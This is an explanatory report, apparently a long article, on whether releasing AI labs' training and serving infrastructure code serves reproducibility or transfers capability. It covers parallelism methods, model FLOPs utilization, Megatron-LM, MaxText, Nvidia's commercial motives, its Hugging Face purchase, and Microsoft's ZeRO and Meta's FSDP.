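# Open release of the code AI labs use to train and serve large models

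## What the code does and why its release is disputed

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust over weeks of training on text and then use to produce answers. Separate software, called infrastructure code, prepares the text, divides the training among thousands of chips, restarts the run when hardware fails, and runs the finished model for users. The companies that write this code have published a good deal of it. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Meta, DeepSeek and Huawei have all put parts of theirs online, with or without a model's weights.

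Some people think releasing this code serves science, because outsiders can check and repeat what a lab reports. Others think it mainly transfers engineering skill to anyone who already has enough chips to train a frontier-class model, meaning one close in ability to the best of its time.

### One run, from web pages to answers

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a run and names the software used at every step. Reflection is an American start-up, and Beam is its first open-weight model, meaning anyone may download the trained parameters. Beam is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 501.3 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to 8 of them, so Beam uses only 23.4 billion parameters to process each token.

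The run begins with a data-processing pipeline, the code that collects, filters, deduplicates and tokenizes text. Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages. It converted them to text with its own parser, which kept the formulas and program code that Reflection says open-source parsers often corrupt or drop. Deleting exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. Classifiers then sorted these into mathematics, code, other technical subjects, English and non-English, and each group went through its own filters. Reflection sorted them before filtering because the standard filters for web text would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the technical web material it ended up using. With other sources added, the pipeline produced 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and Reflection repeated the more valuable ones to reach 23.8 trillion training tokens.

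The tokens then go to the training framework, which splits a model's training across many chips and coordinates them. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text. In the backward pass, the framework computes the gradient, which shows the direction in which a small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. An optimizer then adjusts the parameters accordingly. Reflection's framework, Unicron, grew out of Megatron-LM, which Nvidia publishes.

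A communication library below the framework moves data between chips. Reflection used Nvidia's NCCL, along with an open-source package called HybridEP for the traffic that experts create. Kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a chip, do the arithmetic. Reflection also used open-source kernels, including FlashAttention-4 for attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the text. Reflection found a correctness problem in FlashAttention-4 at the attention head size used in earlier internal versions of the model. It switched to a smaller size, which more kernels support, after seeing no loss of quality.

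These layers interfere with one another in ways that are hard to predict from a description of the model. At one point, a kernel for normalization, a minor rescaling operation, occupied so many of each chip's processing units that the communication library could not get enough of them, and training stalled during data transfers. Reflection switched to a different kernel, which shortened every training step by 10 per cent. The scarce engineering knowledge that people speak of in this field consists of many such findings.

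Hardware also breaks, so checkpointing code regularly saves the parameters, the optimizer's state and the run's position in the data. A run that crashes then loses only the work done since the last save. Beam's main training run used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 graphics processors (GPUs) for 21.9 days and recovered 103 times. The median wait until the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, and the system then took another 34 minutes to return to 90 per cent of full speed. Reflection defines "goodput" as the fraction of time spent on steps that are kept in the finished run. Fixes to failure detection and checkpointing raised it from 73.2 per cent to 92.3 per cent for the last fifth of the run.

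The last layer is the inference engine, which runs a trained model for many users at once. It reads the whole prompt in a stage called prefill, then produces the answer token by token in a stage called decode. It keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache) to avoid recomputing them. Labs also use inference engines in training, so anyone who publishes a good one is also publishing training software. After the main training run, labs now use reinforcement learning, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes as a repeating loop in which the model generates answers, something assesses them, and training updates the model. Generating the answers takes most of the time. Reflection used the open-source engine SGLang for that step and gave it between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs for every GPU that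 did the updating.

### Why one chip is not enough

The size of a model in memory during training is much larger than the size of the file that users download. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, gave the usual accounting. It assumes Adam, a popular optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, and mixed precision, in which the chip does most arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but the optimizer works with 32-bit ones. Each parameter then needs:

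- 2 bytes for its 16-bit value
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the value
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages

Training state takes 16 bytes per parameter in total. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore needs at least 24 gigabytes of it, although the weights fill only 3 gigabytes. A 400-billion-parameter model needs 6.4 terabytes. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) applies the same rule to a 70-billion-parameter model and gets 1,120 gigabytes, while the paper's standard GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. Eighty such GPUs could just hold the 400-billion-parameter model's training state, with no memory left for computation.

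Training requires memory for activations, the intermediate values that the forward pass produces and the backward pass uses. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that activations take up about 60 gigabytes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model processing 32 sequences of a thousand tokens each. A framework can discard most of them and recompute them later, which reduces the memory needed to about 8 gigabytes but requires a third more computation.

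An MoE model needs as much memory for training state as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, because all the experts must be in memory even though each token uses only a few. At 16 bytes per parameter, Beam needs about 8 terabytes.

### Four ways of dividing the work

Frameworks spread a model over many chips using several forms of "parallelism". *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (Amer, Karim and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods by the communication they require between chips, which is usually what limits them.

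**Data parallelism** gives each chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the examples. The copies must apply the same update, so at every step the chips perform an all-reduce, which adds up their gradients and sends each chip the total. With N chips, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, or 245 gigabytes per step in Mehta's example of 70 billion parameters on eight chips. Plain data parallelism saves no memory. The ZeRO method also divides the examples among the chips, but each chip stores only a slice of the training state and fetches the rest when it needs it. In the same example, this cuts the state from 1,120 to 140 gigabytes per chip and multiplies the communication by 1.5.

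**Tensor parallelism** splits the large matrices inside each layer across chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips must then combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. At every layer, they exchange activations in the forward pass and gradients in the backward pass. These exchanges require very fast links, so engineers commonly confine tensor parallelism to a single machine. When Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model across two machines with the version of Megatron-LM available at the time, each GPU delivered less than 5 per cent of its peak speed.

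**Pipeline parallelism** assigns consecutive groups of layers, called stages, to different chips. Each stage passes its activations to the next, and gradients travel back the other way. Only neighbouring stages communicate, so traffic is light. However, later stages sit idle until the first batch reaches them, and earlier stages sit idle until gradients return. Frameworks shrink these gaps, known as bubbles, by splitting each batch into micro-batches and alternating the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another. Some of these schedules have to keep several versions of the weights in memory at once.

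**Expert parallelism** places the experts of an MoE model on different chips. Every MoE layer then needs two all-to-all exchanges, in which each chip sends different data to every other chip. The first sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts, and the second sends them back. This communication is hard to overlap with computation because an expert cannot start until its tokens arrive. The router must also spread tokens evenly, or the other chips will have to wait for a few busy ones. By the end of Beam's main run, the busiest expert handled 1.04 times an even share.

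Large runs combine these methods, and the right combination depends on how the GPUs are connected. Inside one of Reflection's racks, each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of two-way bandwidth. Between racks, it has 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Reflection therefore split attention and experts only across GPUs in the same rack, using 64 of the 72 GPUs and keeping the others as spares. A company with different racks could use the same method but would have to work out its own layout.

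### How long a run takes

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures the effect of all this engineering. It is the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own computation. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines MFU as the tokens processed per second, times the operations each token requires, divided by the peak operations per second. The calculation comes from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model, and *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows it. Waiting for data lowers MFU, as does recomputing activations, which occupies the chip with operations that MFU does not count.

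The operations per token are easy to approximate. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass costs about twice as much, which makes six operations per parameter per token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces this kind of estimate to OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and, for MoE models, counts only the active parameters. If N is the number of parameters active per token and D the number of training tokens, the training time is

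T = 6ND / (chips × peak × MFU)

Every input to this estimate comes from Beam. At six operations per parameter per token, training 23.4 billion parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 6,144 GPUs have a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, and average MFU was 18 per cent, so together they performed about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, the run would take 1.34 million seconds, or 15.5 days. It actually took 21.9 days, of which 77 per cent, about 16.9 days, went on steps that counted. The rest went on crashes, restarts and 1.7 days in which the cluster did other work.

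Doubling MFU shortens T as much as doubling the number of chips does. If Reflection had reached 36 per cent MFU, the formula would put the run at under eight days, or 15.5 days on half the GPUs. This is why companies invest in kernels and communication code, and why efficiency software matters more to a developer who cannot buy all the chips it wants.

MFU is a poor way to rank training systems, however. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 558 trillion operations per second on GPUs with a peak of 989 trillion. That is an MFU of 56 per cent, far above Beam's, on a job that 128 GPUs could finish in about five days. Small jobs need less communication, and model design also affects MFU. *EMO* (2026), a paper on training MoE models, reports that going from 8 experts to 128 made each training step take 1.72 times as long in a model with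 4 billion active parameters, although the arithmetic per token stayed the same. With 1.1 billion active parameters, each step took only 1.08 times as long. Good infrastructure code can recover the most lost efficiency in large sparse models.

### Code and weights are separate choices

A developer can publish its training code, its weights, both or neither, and well-known cases fill all four positions.

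| | Weights public | Weights private |
|---|---|---|
| **Training code public** | OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Turing-NLG, trained with DeepSpeed (Microsoft) |
| **Training code private** | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released OLMo 3 with its weights, code and training data. Meta let people download Llama 3.1 405B but did not publish the code used to train it. Microsoft released training code but kept the weights of Turing-NLG, which at 17 billion parameters was then the largest language model. Rajbhandari and colleagues put ZeRO into DeepSpeed, an open-source library, and reported that ZeRO had been used to train Turing-NLG. OpenAI sells access to GPT-4 and has published neither its weights nor its training code.

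Someone with a model's weights can use and adapt that model, while someone with the code can make another one, given data and chips. But *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that released code is largely unrunnable if it calls on libraries that only the original company has. The paper distinguishes what a developer has made available from what people can use in practice, and it counts money and computing power among the conditions of use. It estimates that even running Llama 3.1 405B, without training it, took at least eight GPUs, at a cost of about $200,000 in early 2025.

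### The two readings

One argument for releasing the code is reproducibility. Solaiman and colleagues write that full access to code "can empower researchers to reproduce and build on existing work." The argument is strongest where researchers have tried to reproduce published results. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of recommendation software, describes an earlier project that re-ran neural recommendation methods from prestigious conferences. Of the 12 methods that the researchers managed to reproduce, 11 did worse than conceptually simple alternatives. The field had been reporting progress that did not hold up in a fair comparison, and working implementations made that comparison possible.

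Recommendation systems are far cheaper to retrain than frontier-class language models, so the precedent only partly applies. The same audit describes released code as necessary but not sufficient for reproducibility, because a system's behaviour also depends on configurations, tuning and inputs that the code does not contain. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the released code is the code that ran. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which concerns fully open search systems, usefully distinguishes openness, meaning whether data and code are available, from whether they "work as advertised". A successful reproduction must reach the same results within normal variation, but it need not yield identical weights, because differences in hardware and in the order of operations will change the weights even with the same code, data and random seed.

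The transfer reading is based on who can use the code. A framework that coordinates thousands of chips is most valuable to the few actors that have them: large companies, well-funded start-ups and some states. These actors may lack the experience of making a cluster work, which others gained through long, expensive runs full of failures. Publishing the code gives them the benefit of that experience for free. Solaiman and colleagues raise a related worry, noting that withholding code can prevent malicious actors from reproducing a system. The transfer reading is broader, since a rival company or government need not be malicious to gain from the code.

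Some publishers regard the transfer as the purpose of release. With ZeRO, Rajbhandari and colleagues wanted to "catalyze the evolution and democratization of large model training at scale", and they stressed that data scientists could now train models of up to 13 billion parameters without redesigning them for several chips. ZeRO could in principle fit a trillion-parameter model onto 1,024 GPUs of the day, but they expected that training it on such a cluster might take more than a year. Although the software had removed the memory limit, only those who could afford more computing power could train such a model faster.

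The contents of a release and what people did with it both help in choosing between these readings. Someone checking a result needs data, settings, intermediate checkpoints and logs, whereas kernels and communication code for very large clusters mostly help someone planning a very large run. Independent teams repeating a result, finding an error or testing a claimed method on a smaller model would support the reproducibility reading. The absence of full-scale repetitions would count only weakly against it, since *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026), a study of how people collaborate on open models, finds that a lack of resources often prevents them. New developers reaching the frontier class with borrowed frameworks would support the transfer reading, and Reflection's use of Megatron-LM shows at least that such borrowing happens.

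Borrowing alone does not show how much a release transferred. Reflection also wrote its own page parser and cluster scheduler, and it learned from experience how to recover from failures. The transfer reading depends on how many more months or engineers a capable team would have needed, or how many points of MFU it would have lost, if it had had to start from papers and its own experiments instead of the published code.

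## Megatron-LM and MaxText: training code from companies that sell computing power

Megatron-LM, the framework that Reflection adapted for Beam, began as the code behind a 2019 research paper from Nvidia. Nvidia, which has the largest share of the AI chip market, charges nothing for the framework. Google similarly publishes MaxText, a free program for training language models on its own chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs) that it rents out through its cloud service. Both companies earn money when other people train models, so each has a commercial reason to help more people learn how.

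### Splitting one layer

In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) wanted to train models too large for one GPU without building a new compiler. Two earlier systems from Google, GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow, required developers to rewrite their models. The Nvidia team instead added a few communication operations to an ordinary model written in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for neural networks.

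Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention block followed by a block called a multi-layer perceptron. The perceptron multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

Y = GeLU(XA), then Z = YB

GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. This limits how a framework can divide the work. If two GPUs split A by rows, each has only part of the sum behind every entry of XA, so they must add their parts before applying GeLU. If the parts are 3 and −3, their sum is 0, and GeLU of 0 is 0. Applying GeLU to each part before adding would give about 3.

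Megatron-LM splits A by columns, so each GPU computes some entries of XA completely and can apply GeLU to them on its own. It splits B by rows to match. The first GPU multiplies its half of Y by the top half of B, the second multiplies its half by the bottom half, and the two products add up to Z. The GPUs therefore communicate only once in the forward pass, when an all-reduce at the end of the block sums the products.

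Attention divides even more easily because its "heads" are independent. Each GPU computes its own heads, and a second all-reduce sums the results after the block's output matrix. The backward pass needs two more, for a total of four per layer. Every GPU repeats small operations such as normalization because this is faster than sending the results between GPUs. At the end of the model, every token has a score for each of about 50,000 vocabulary entries. The GPUs exchange values for the prediction error instead of these scores, which greatly reduces the amount of data they send.

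Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. They split each copy of the model across eight GPUs and trained 64 copies in parallel on different data. The system sustained 15.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (15.1 petaFLOP/s), or 76 per cent of the speed it would have reached if each GPU had run as fast as one working alone. A GPU working alone reached only 30 per cent of its theoretical peak, so the whole system ran at about 23 per cent of its peak. The team published its code along with the training and evaluation pipelines.

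### Adding a pipeline

Tensor parallelism of this kind stops working well once a model outgrows a single server. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, put the limit at about 20 billion parameters on servers with eight A100 GPUs. Beyond that, slow links between servers delay the computation, and the slices of each matrix become too small to keep a GPU busy.

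Megatron-LM combines tensor parallelism within each server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism across copies of the model. If t GPUs share each layer, p is the number of pipeline stages, and d is the number of copies, the run needs t × p × d GPUs. A run with a trillion-parameter model used t = 8 and p = 64, so each copy occupied 512 GPUs and six copies occupied 3,072.

The cost of a pipeline is its bubble of idle time, which is easy to calculate. Let a forward pass through one stage take time f and a backward pass take time b. The last stage waits for p − 1 forward passes before it can start, and the first stage waits through p − 1 backward passes at the end. Idle time is therefore (p − 1)(f + b). With m micro-batches, useful work takes m(f + b), so

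bubble ÷ useful time = (p − 1) / m

A pipeline with four stages and eight micro-batches wastes 37.5 per cent (3/8) as much time as it spends computing. Raising the number of micro-batches to 64 cuts this to 4.7 per cent but also makes the batch larger, and developers cannot enlarge batches indefinitely without affecting how well the model learns.

Narayanan and colleagues also shrank the bubble with a method they called interleaving. In a 16-layer model on four GPUs, the first GPU would normally hold layers 1 to 4. With interleaving, it holds layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and each micro-batch passes through it twice. Each pass takes half as long, so the next GPU can start sooner. If each GPU holds v chunks of layers, the bubble falls to (p − 1) / (v × m).

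| Stages (p) | Micro-batches (m) | Chunks per GPU (v) | Bubble as a share of useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 64 | 512 | 1 | 12.3% |
| 64 | 512 | 2 | 6.2% |

The last two rows use the layout of the trillion-parameter model. Each of its six copies processed 512 of the 3,072 sequences in a batch, which makes 512 micro-batches if each micro-batch held one sequence. The model had 128 layers, so each of the 64 stages held two layers, which interleaving could split into at most two chunks.

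Interleaving also multiplies the traffic between stages by v. After an all-reduce, the eight GPUs in a server hold identical results, so Narayanan and colleagues reduced the traffic by having each GPU send only one-eighth of the result through its own network card. The receiving server then reassembles the pieces over its fast internal links. This raised throughput by up to 11 per cent in communication-heavy settings. Interleaving itself raised throughput by 10 per cent or more, although the gain shrank with larger batches, as expected from the formula.

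The trillion-parameter model ran at 502 petaFLOP/s, or 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU, 52 per cent of the chip's peak. That percentage includes the operations used to recompute activations, which MFU excludes. These make up about a quarter of the total, so the MFU was about 39 per cent. The team estimated from the measured speed that training on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days.

Much of the paper's practical value is its advice on choosing t, p and d. In its experiments, poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism halved throughput, even on a cluster with very fast links. On a GPT-3-sized model with 1,536 GPUs, Megatron-LM's combination delivered 141 teraFLOP/s per GPU, compared with 44 for ZeRO alone. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that combining ZeRO with tensor parallelism might narrow the gap.

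### Megatron Core on current chips

Nvidia now maintains the central parts of the framework as a library called Megatron Core. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a technical report Nvidia published in March 2026, gives the library's speed on Blackwell chips (GB200 and GB300) and on the older H100.

| Model | GPUs | Arithmetic | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Tokens per second per GPU |
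|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 | 4,730 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 4,020 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 3,298 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 1,412 |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 320 | 2,132 |

Faster chips account for most of the rise since 2021. Qwen3-235B, an MoE model from Alibaba, used only about 32 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, a smaller share than the trillion-parameter dense model reached on A100s. MoE models are harder to run efficiently because they break the work into small pieces. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication took about 70 per cent of execution time in Meta's dense Llama 3 405B and under 50 per cent in DeepSeek-V3. Without optimization, exchanging tokens between experts could take up to 60 per cent of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3.

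Megatron Core lets developers choose separate layouts for attention and for the experts, a technique that Nvidia calls Parallel Folding. On H100s, Nvidia split the attention matrices of DeepSeek-V3 across two GPUs but kept each expert whole on one. The best settings also depended on the chip. On H100s, the main problem was traffic between servers, which Nvidia overlapped with computation. On GB200s, whose fast links connect 72 GPUs, the CPUs could not issue instructions to the GPUs fast enough. Nvidia fixed this with CUDA Graphs, which record a long sequence of kernels and launch it in one go.

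These are benchmark figures, and a real run would be slower. Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens evenly, so no expert was overloaded. Beam's average MFU works out to about 405 teraFLOP/s per GPU, a third of Nvidia's figure for the same chip. The two differ in model, cluster size and precision, but the gap gives some idea of how much work is left for a developer's own engineers.

The published code compares better with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that training V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which works out at about 1,540 tokens per second per GPU. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Megatron Core's 1,412 tokens per second on H100s is within 10% of that. Within about 15 months, a team could therefore use downloaded code to get most of the speed that DeepSeek's engineers had worked out for themselves,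 provided it could keep its model's experts evenly loaded.

Nvidia's report includes the settings for each benchmark and a step-by-step guide to tuning other models. Someone with 256 GB200s could use the settings to check Nvidia's speed claims, but not to check whether a published model is as capable as its developer says. The tuning guide is much more useful to a company planning a large run.

### MaxText and what Google keeps

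MaxText does the same job as Megatron-LM but leaves more of it to a compiler. It is written in JAX, an open-source Python library from Google. JAX takes a numerical function, derives the code for its gradient, and passes both to a compiler called XLA, which produces instructions for TPUs, GPUs or ordinary processors.

In Megatron-LM, engineers decided where each all-reduce should go. In JAX, a developer arranges the chips in a grid, names its axes (say, "data" and "tensor"), and labels each matrix with the axis along which to split it. The XLA compiler then works out where the chips must communicate. If the developer labels A for splitting by columns and B by rows, the compiler can produce the same single all-reduce that Shoeybi and colleagues inserted by hand. The developer can try a new layout by changing only the labels, but may find it hard to correct a poor choice by the compiler.

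Google presents MaxText as a starting point that other developers can copy and modify. It comes with settings for Google's open-weight Gemma models and several other families, including Llama. It runs on Nvidia's GPUs as well as on TPUs. In November 2023, Google announced that it had run a MaxText job across 50,944 TPUs as a demonstration of scale. The job did not produce a finished model.

Google has not released the code, data or weights of Gemini, its flagship family of models. It has said that it trained Gemini with JAX and Pathways, a system that coordinates computation across many groups of TPUs. Cloud customers have been able to use Pathways since 2025, but without its source code. Google also supplies the part of the compiler that generates TPU instructions only as a binary, so outsiders can read and change the upper layers of the software but not the layer closest to the chip.

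Nvidia draws a similar line. Megatron-LM is open, while CUDA, the platform for programming Nvidia's GPUs, is free to use but largely closed.

### Why a chip seller gives software away

Anyone who trains a model needs chips, software and engineers. If the software is free and works well, more projects become affordable, and all of them need chips. Economists call goods that people use together complements, and a fall in the price of one usually raises demand for the other. A company that makes its money on chips can therefore profit from giving away software.

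Better software does not automatically raise chip sales, because it also reduces the number of chips each run needs. If new code halves that number, sales rise only if developers more than double the amount of training they do. A seller might also release code to keep customers from leaving. Code that runs best on its chips makes a rival's chips look slower and more troublesome, even if they are equally good. Nvidia's conduct gives some evidence that it wants both to grow the market and to keep its customers.

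Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice-president who co-wrote both Megatron papers, discussed the company's Nemotron models in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026. He called investing in them "a business decision", not charity. He said Nvidia trains its own models partly because it has to know what future chips should do well, and customers keep much of that knowledge to themselves. Kari Briski, another Nvidia executive, told Big Technology that training models informs the design of its GPUs, storage and networking. Nvidia could train models for these purposes without publishing anything, but Catanzaro also gave a reason that explains publication, which is that Nvidia has more opportunities to sell whenever more people build with AI.

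His colleague Jonathan Cohen made the connection to hardware more explicit on Nvidia's AI Podcast in 2025. He argued that customers get the benefit of a faster chip by buying it, but a better training method or dataset has to reach them some other way, and open source is "a delivery mechanism" for it. Catanzaro said on the same programme that successive versions of Nemotron's training data had made training four times faster, so he regarded the data as part of what Nvidia offers along with its chips.

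Nemotron releases therefore contain much more than weights. Nvidia published training recipes, code and datasets with Nemotron 3 Nano, a 31.6-billion-parameter model released in December 2025. It trained the Nemotron 3 family with Megatron Core. Cohen said outsiders have everything they need to reproduce Nvidia's work and could leave out any data that their own policies ruled out. An independent team would have to repeat the training to confirm Nvidia's claim. However, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who conducted the Interconnects interview, said his group regularly consulted Nemotron's datasets when revising its own training methods.

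These datasets work equally well on any company's chips, so they do little to tie anyone to Nvidia. This matters little to Nvidia because it supplies most of the market and will probably get most of any new business. Google has more to lose because it sells access to Gemini as well as computing power, and a rival that learned how Google trains Gemini might take customers from it. This would explain why Google publishes a general training program and keeps its best recipe private, although Google has not given that as its reason.

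### Licences and rival chips

Megatron-LM's licence lets anyone, including Nvidia's competitors, use, modify and sell the code. AMD, which makes rival GPUs, maintains its own version. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that two of Megatron-LM's techniques should also work on other kinds of chip: dividing a model to minimize communication, and merging small operations to reduce memory traffic.

Many of the newer speed gains are harder to transfer to rival chips. Megatron Core's fastest results depend on CUDA Graphs, Nvidia's 8-bit number formats and communication code for its NVLink connections. A rival can copy the design but has to write and tune its own equivalents, as Huawei does with CANN, its platform for Ascend chips. CUDA's licence also forbids users to reverse-engineer its output to run it on other companies' hardware, which suggests that Nvidia wants more than a larger market. Its open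 training code may therefore help it keep customers, even though that code's licence leaves them free to switch.

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face has made this a question for regulators. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models, with more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). He promised that the site would continue to support every model builder and many kinds of chip, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. He also noted that Nvidia had put more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the site, more than any other contributor.

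Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* links the purchase to Nvidia's wish for greater demand for its hardware. Critics worry more about control. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), some commenters pointed out that Nvidia could keep Huang's promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls that Delangue had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, although Huang says Delangue proposed the sale.

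The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. It has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. These inquiries do not establish wrongdoing. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet judge how it will treat rival chips there. The price suggests that Nvidia expects a large commercial return from being at the centre of open AI development.

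### Other reasons to publish

Chip sales may not explain why Nvidia made Megatron-LM public in 2019. A research group developed it, and researchers often publish code with their papers because colleagues expect it and it helps others build on their work. The 2021 paper had co-authors from Stanford and Microsoft as well as Nvidia. Catanzaro said that Nvidia's understanding of the benefits of openness had developed during 2025 and that the company had earlier been "a little gun-shy" about some of these investments, so his account of Nvidia's strategy in 2026 is weak evidence about the 2019 decision.

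Publishing can also help with hiring. Catanzaro began using CUDA as a graduate student at Berkeley in 2006, after Nvidia's chief scientist visited and encouraged him to try it, and he now runs one of Nvidia's research groups. His story shows how early contact with a company's software can lead to a career there. However, showing that hiring was a reason for releasing Megatron-LM would require data on many recruits.

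There is better evidence that Nvidia gains from other people's improvements. Megatron Core uses DeepEP, DeepSeek's open-source library for moving tokens between experts, in its H100 benchmarks. On Blackwell, it uses HybridEP, whose code is in a branch of DeepSeek's repository. Cohen said Nvidia's researchers often test ideas on open models from other companies. An open framework makes such exchanges easier, but the improvements also make Nvidia's chips more attractive, so this benefit is hard to separate from the commercial one.

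Nvidia and Google publish training code but keep the software layers closest to their chips, including CUDA and the TPU compiler, largely closed. Their interest in selling computing power explains this boundary more easily than a general commitment to open research, which would be a reason to publish those layers too. That interest cannot be the only reason companies release training code, though, since Meta makes most of its money from advertising and also publishes such code.

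## DeepSpeed, FSDP and NCCLX: training code from Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta buy most of their AI chips from other companies and compete with other labs to build models. Microsoft rents out computing power through its Azure cloud, so free training software may bring it some customers, as it does for Google. That reason hardly applies to Meta, yet Meta pays engineers to write training software and then gives it to rivals. Only a company with tens of thousands of GPUs could make full use of some of this software.

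### ZeRO, stage by stage

ZeRO, the core of Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, gives each GPU a slice, or shard, of the training state instead of a full copy. Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced this sharding in three cumulative stages.

Microsoft's researchers first split up the optimizer state, which takes up 12 of the 16 bytes that each parameter needs. With 64 GPUs, each one updates only a sixty-fourth of the parameters, so it needs the optimizer state only for those. The GPUs then send each other the updated parameters.

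The gradients can be split next, because a GPU that updates one slice of the parameters needs only the gradients for that slice. As the backward pass produces gradients, the GPUs add them up, send each total to the GPU that needs it, and free the memory.

The last stage shards the parameters themselves. Just before a layer runs, each GPU collects the missing slices of that layer from the other GPUs, does the computation, and then discards those slices.

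The table below shows the results for a model with P parameters on G GPUs. The third column uses the paper's example of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs.

| What the GPUs shard | Bytes per GPU | Example | Values moved per GPU per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16P | 120 GB | 2P |
| Optimizer state | 4P + 12P/G | 31.4 GB | 2P |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 2P + 14P/G | 16.6 GB | 2P |
| Optimizer state, gradients and parameters | 16P/G | 1.9 GB | 3P |

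The last column shows that most of the saving requires no extra communication. An all-reduce consists of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, each of which moves P values. The reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and leaves each GPU with the totals for one slice, and the all-gather then gives every GPU all the slices. Ordinary data parallelism performs both on the gradients, for a total of 2P. ZeRO also totals 2P, because it performs the reduce-scatter on the gradients, updates the parameters, and performs the all-gather on the new parameters. Sharding the parameters as well raises the total to 3P, because the GPUs discard the slices they received from each other after the forward pass and need another all-gather for the backward pass.

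On 64 GPUs with 32 gigabytes each, plain data parallelism could not train a model of even 1.5 billion parameters. By the paper's estimate, the three stages raised the limit to about 7.5 billion, 14 billion and 128 billion parameters, respectively. Microsoft's first version sharded only the optimizer state and gradients. Between 64 and 400 GPUs, doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled its training speed on a 60-billion-parameter model, because each GPU stored a smaller share of that data and had more memory for larger batches.

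Groups outside Microsoft soon trained large models with DeepSpeed. In 2022 BigScience, an international group of researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, used Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer.

### FSDP and TorchTitan

Meta built the same idea into PyTorch, which it had created. Facebook (2021), as the company was then called, introduced Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) to make large models easier to train. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats FSDP and the last stage of ZeRO as the same method, and their sequence of operations is identical. Like ZeRO, FSDP differs from Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism in that the GPUs divide the storage of a layer, but each one computes the whole layer for its own examples.

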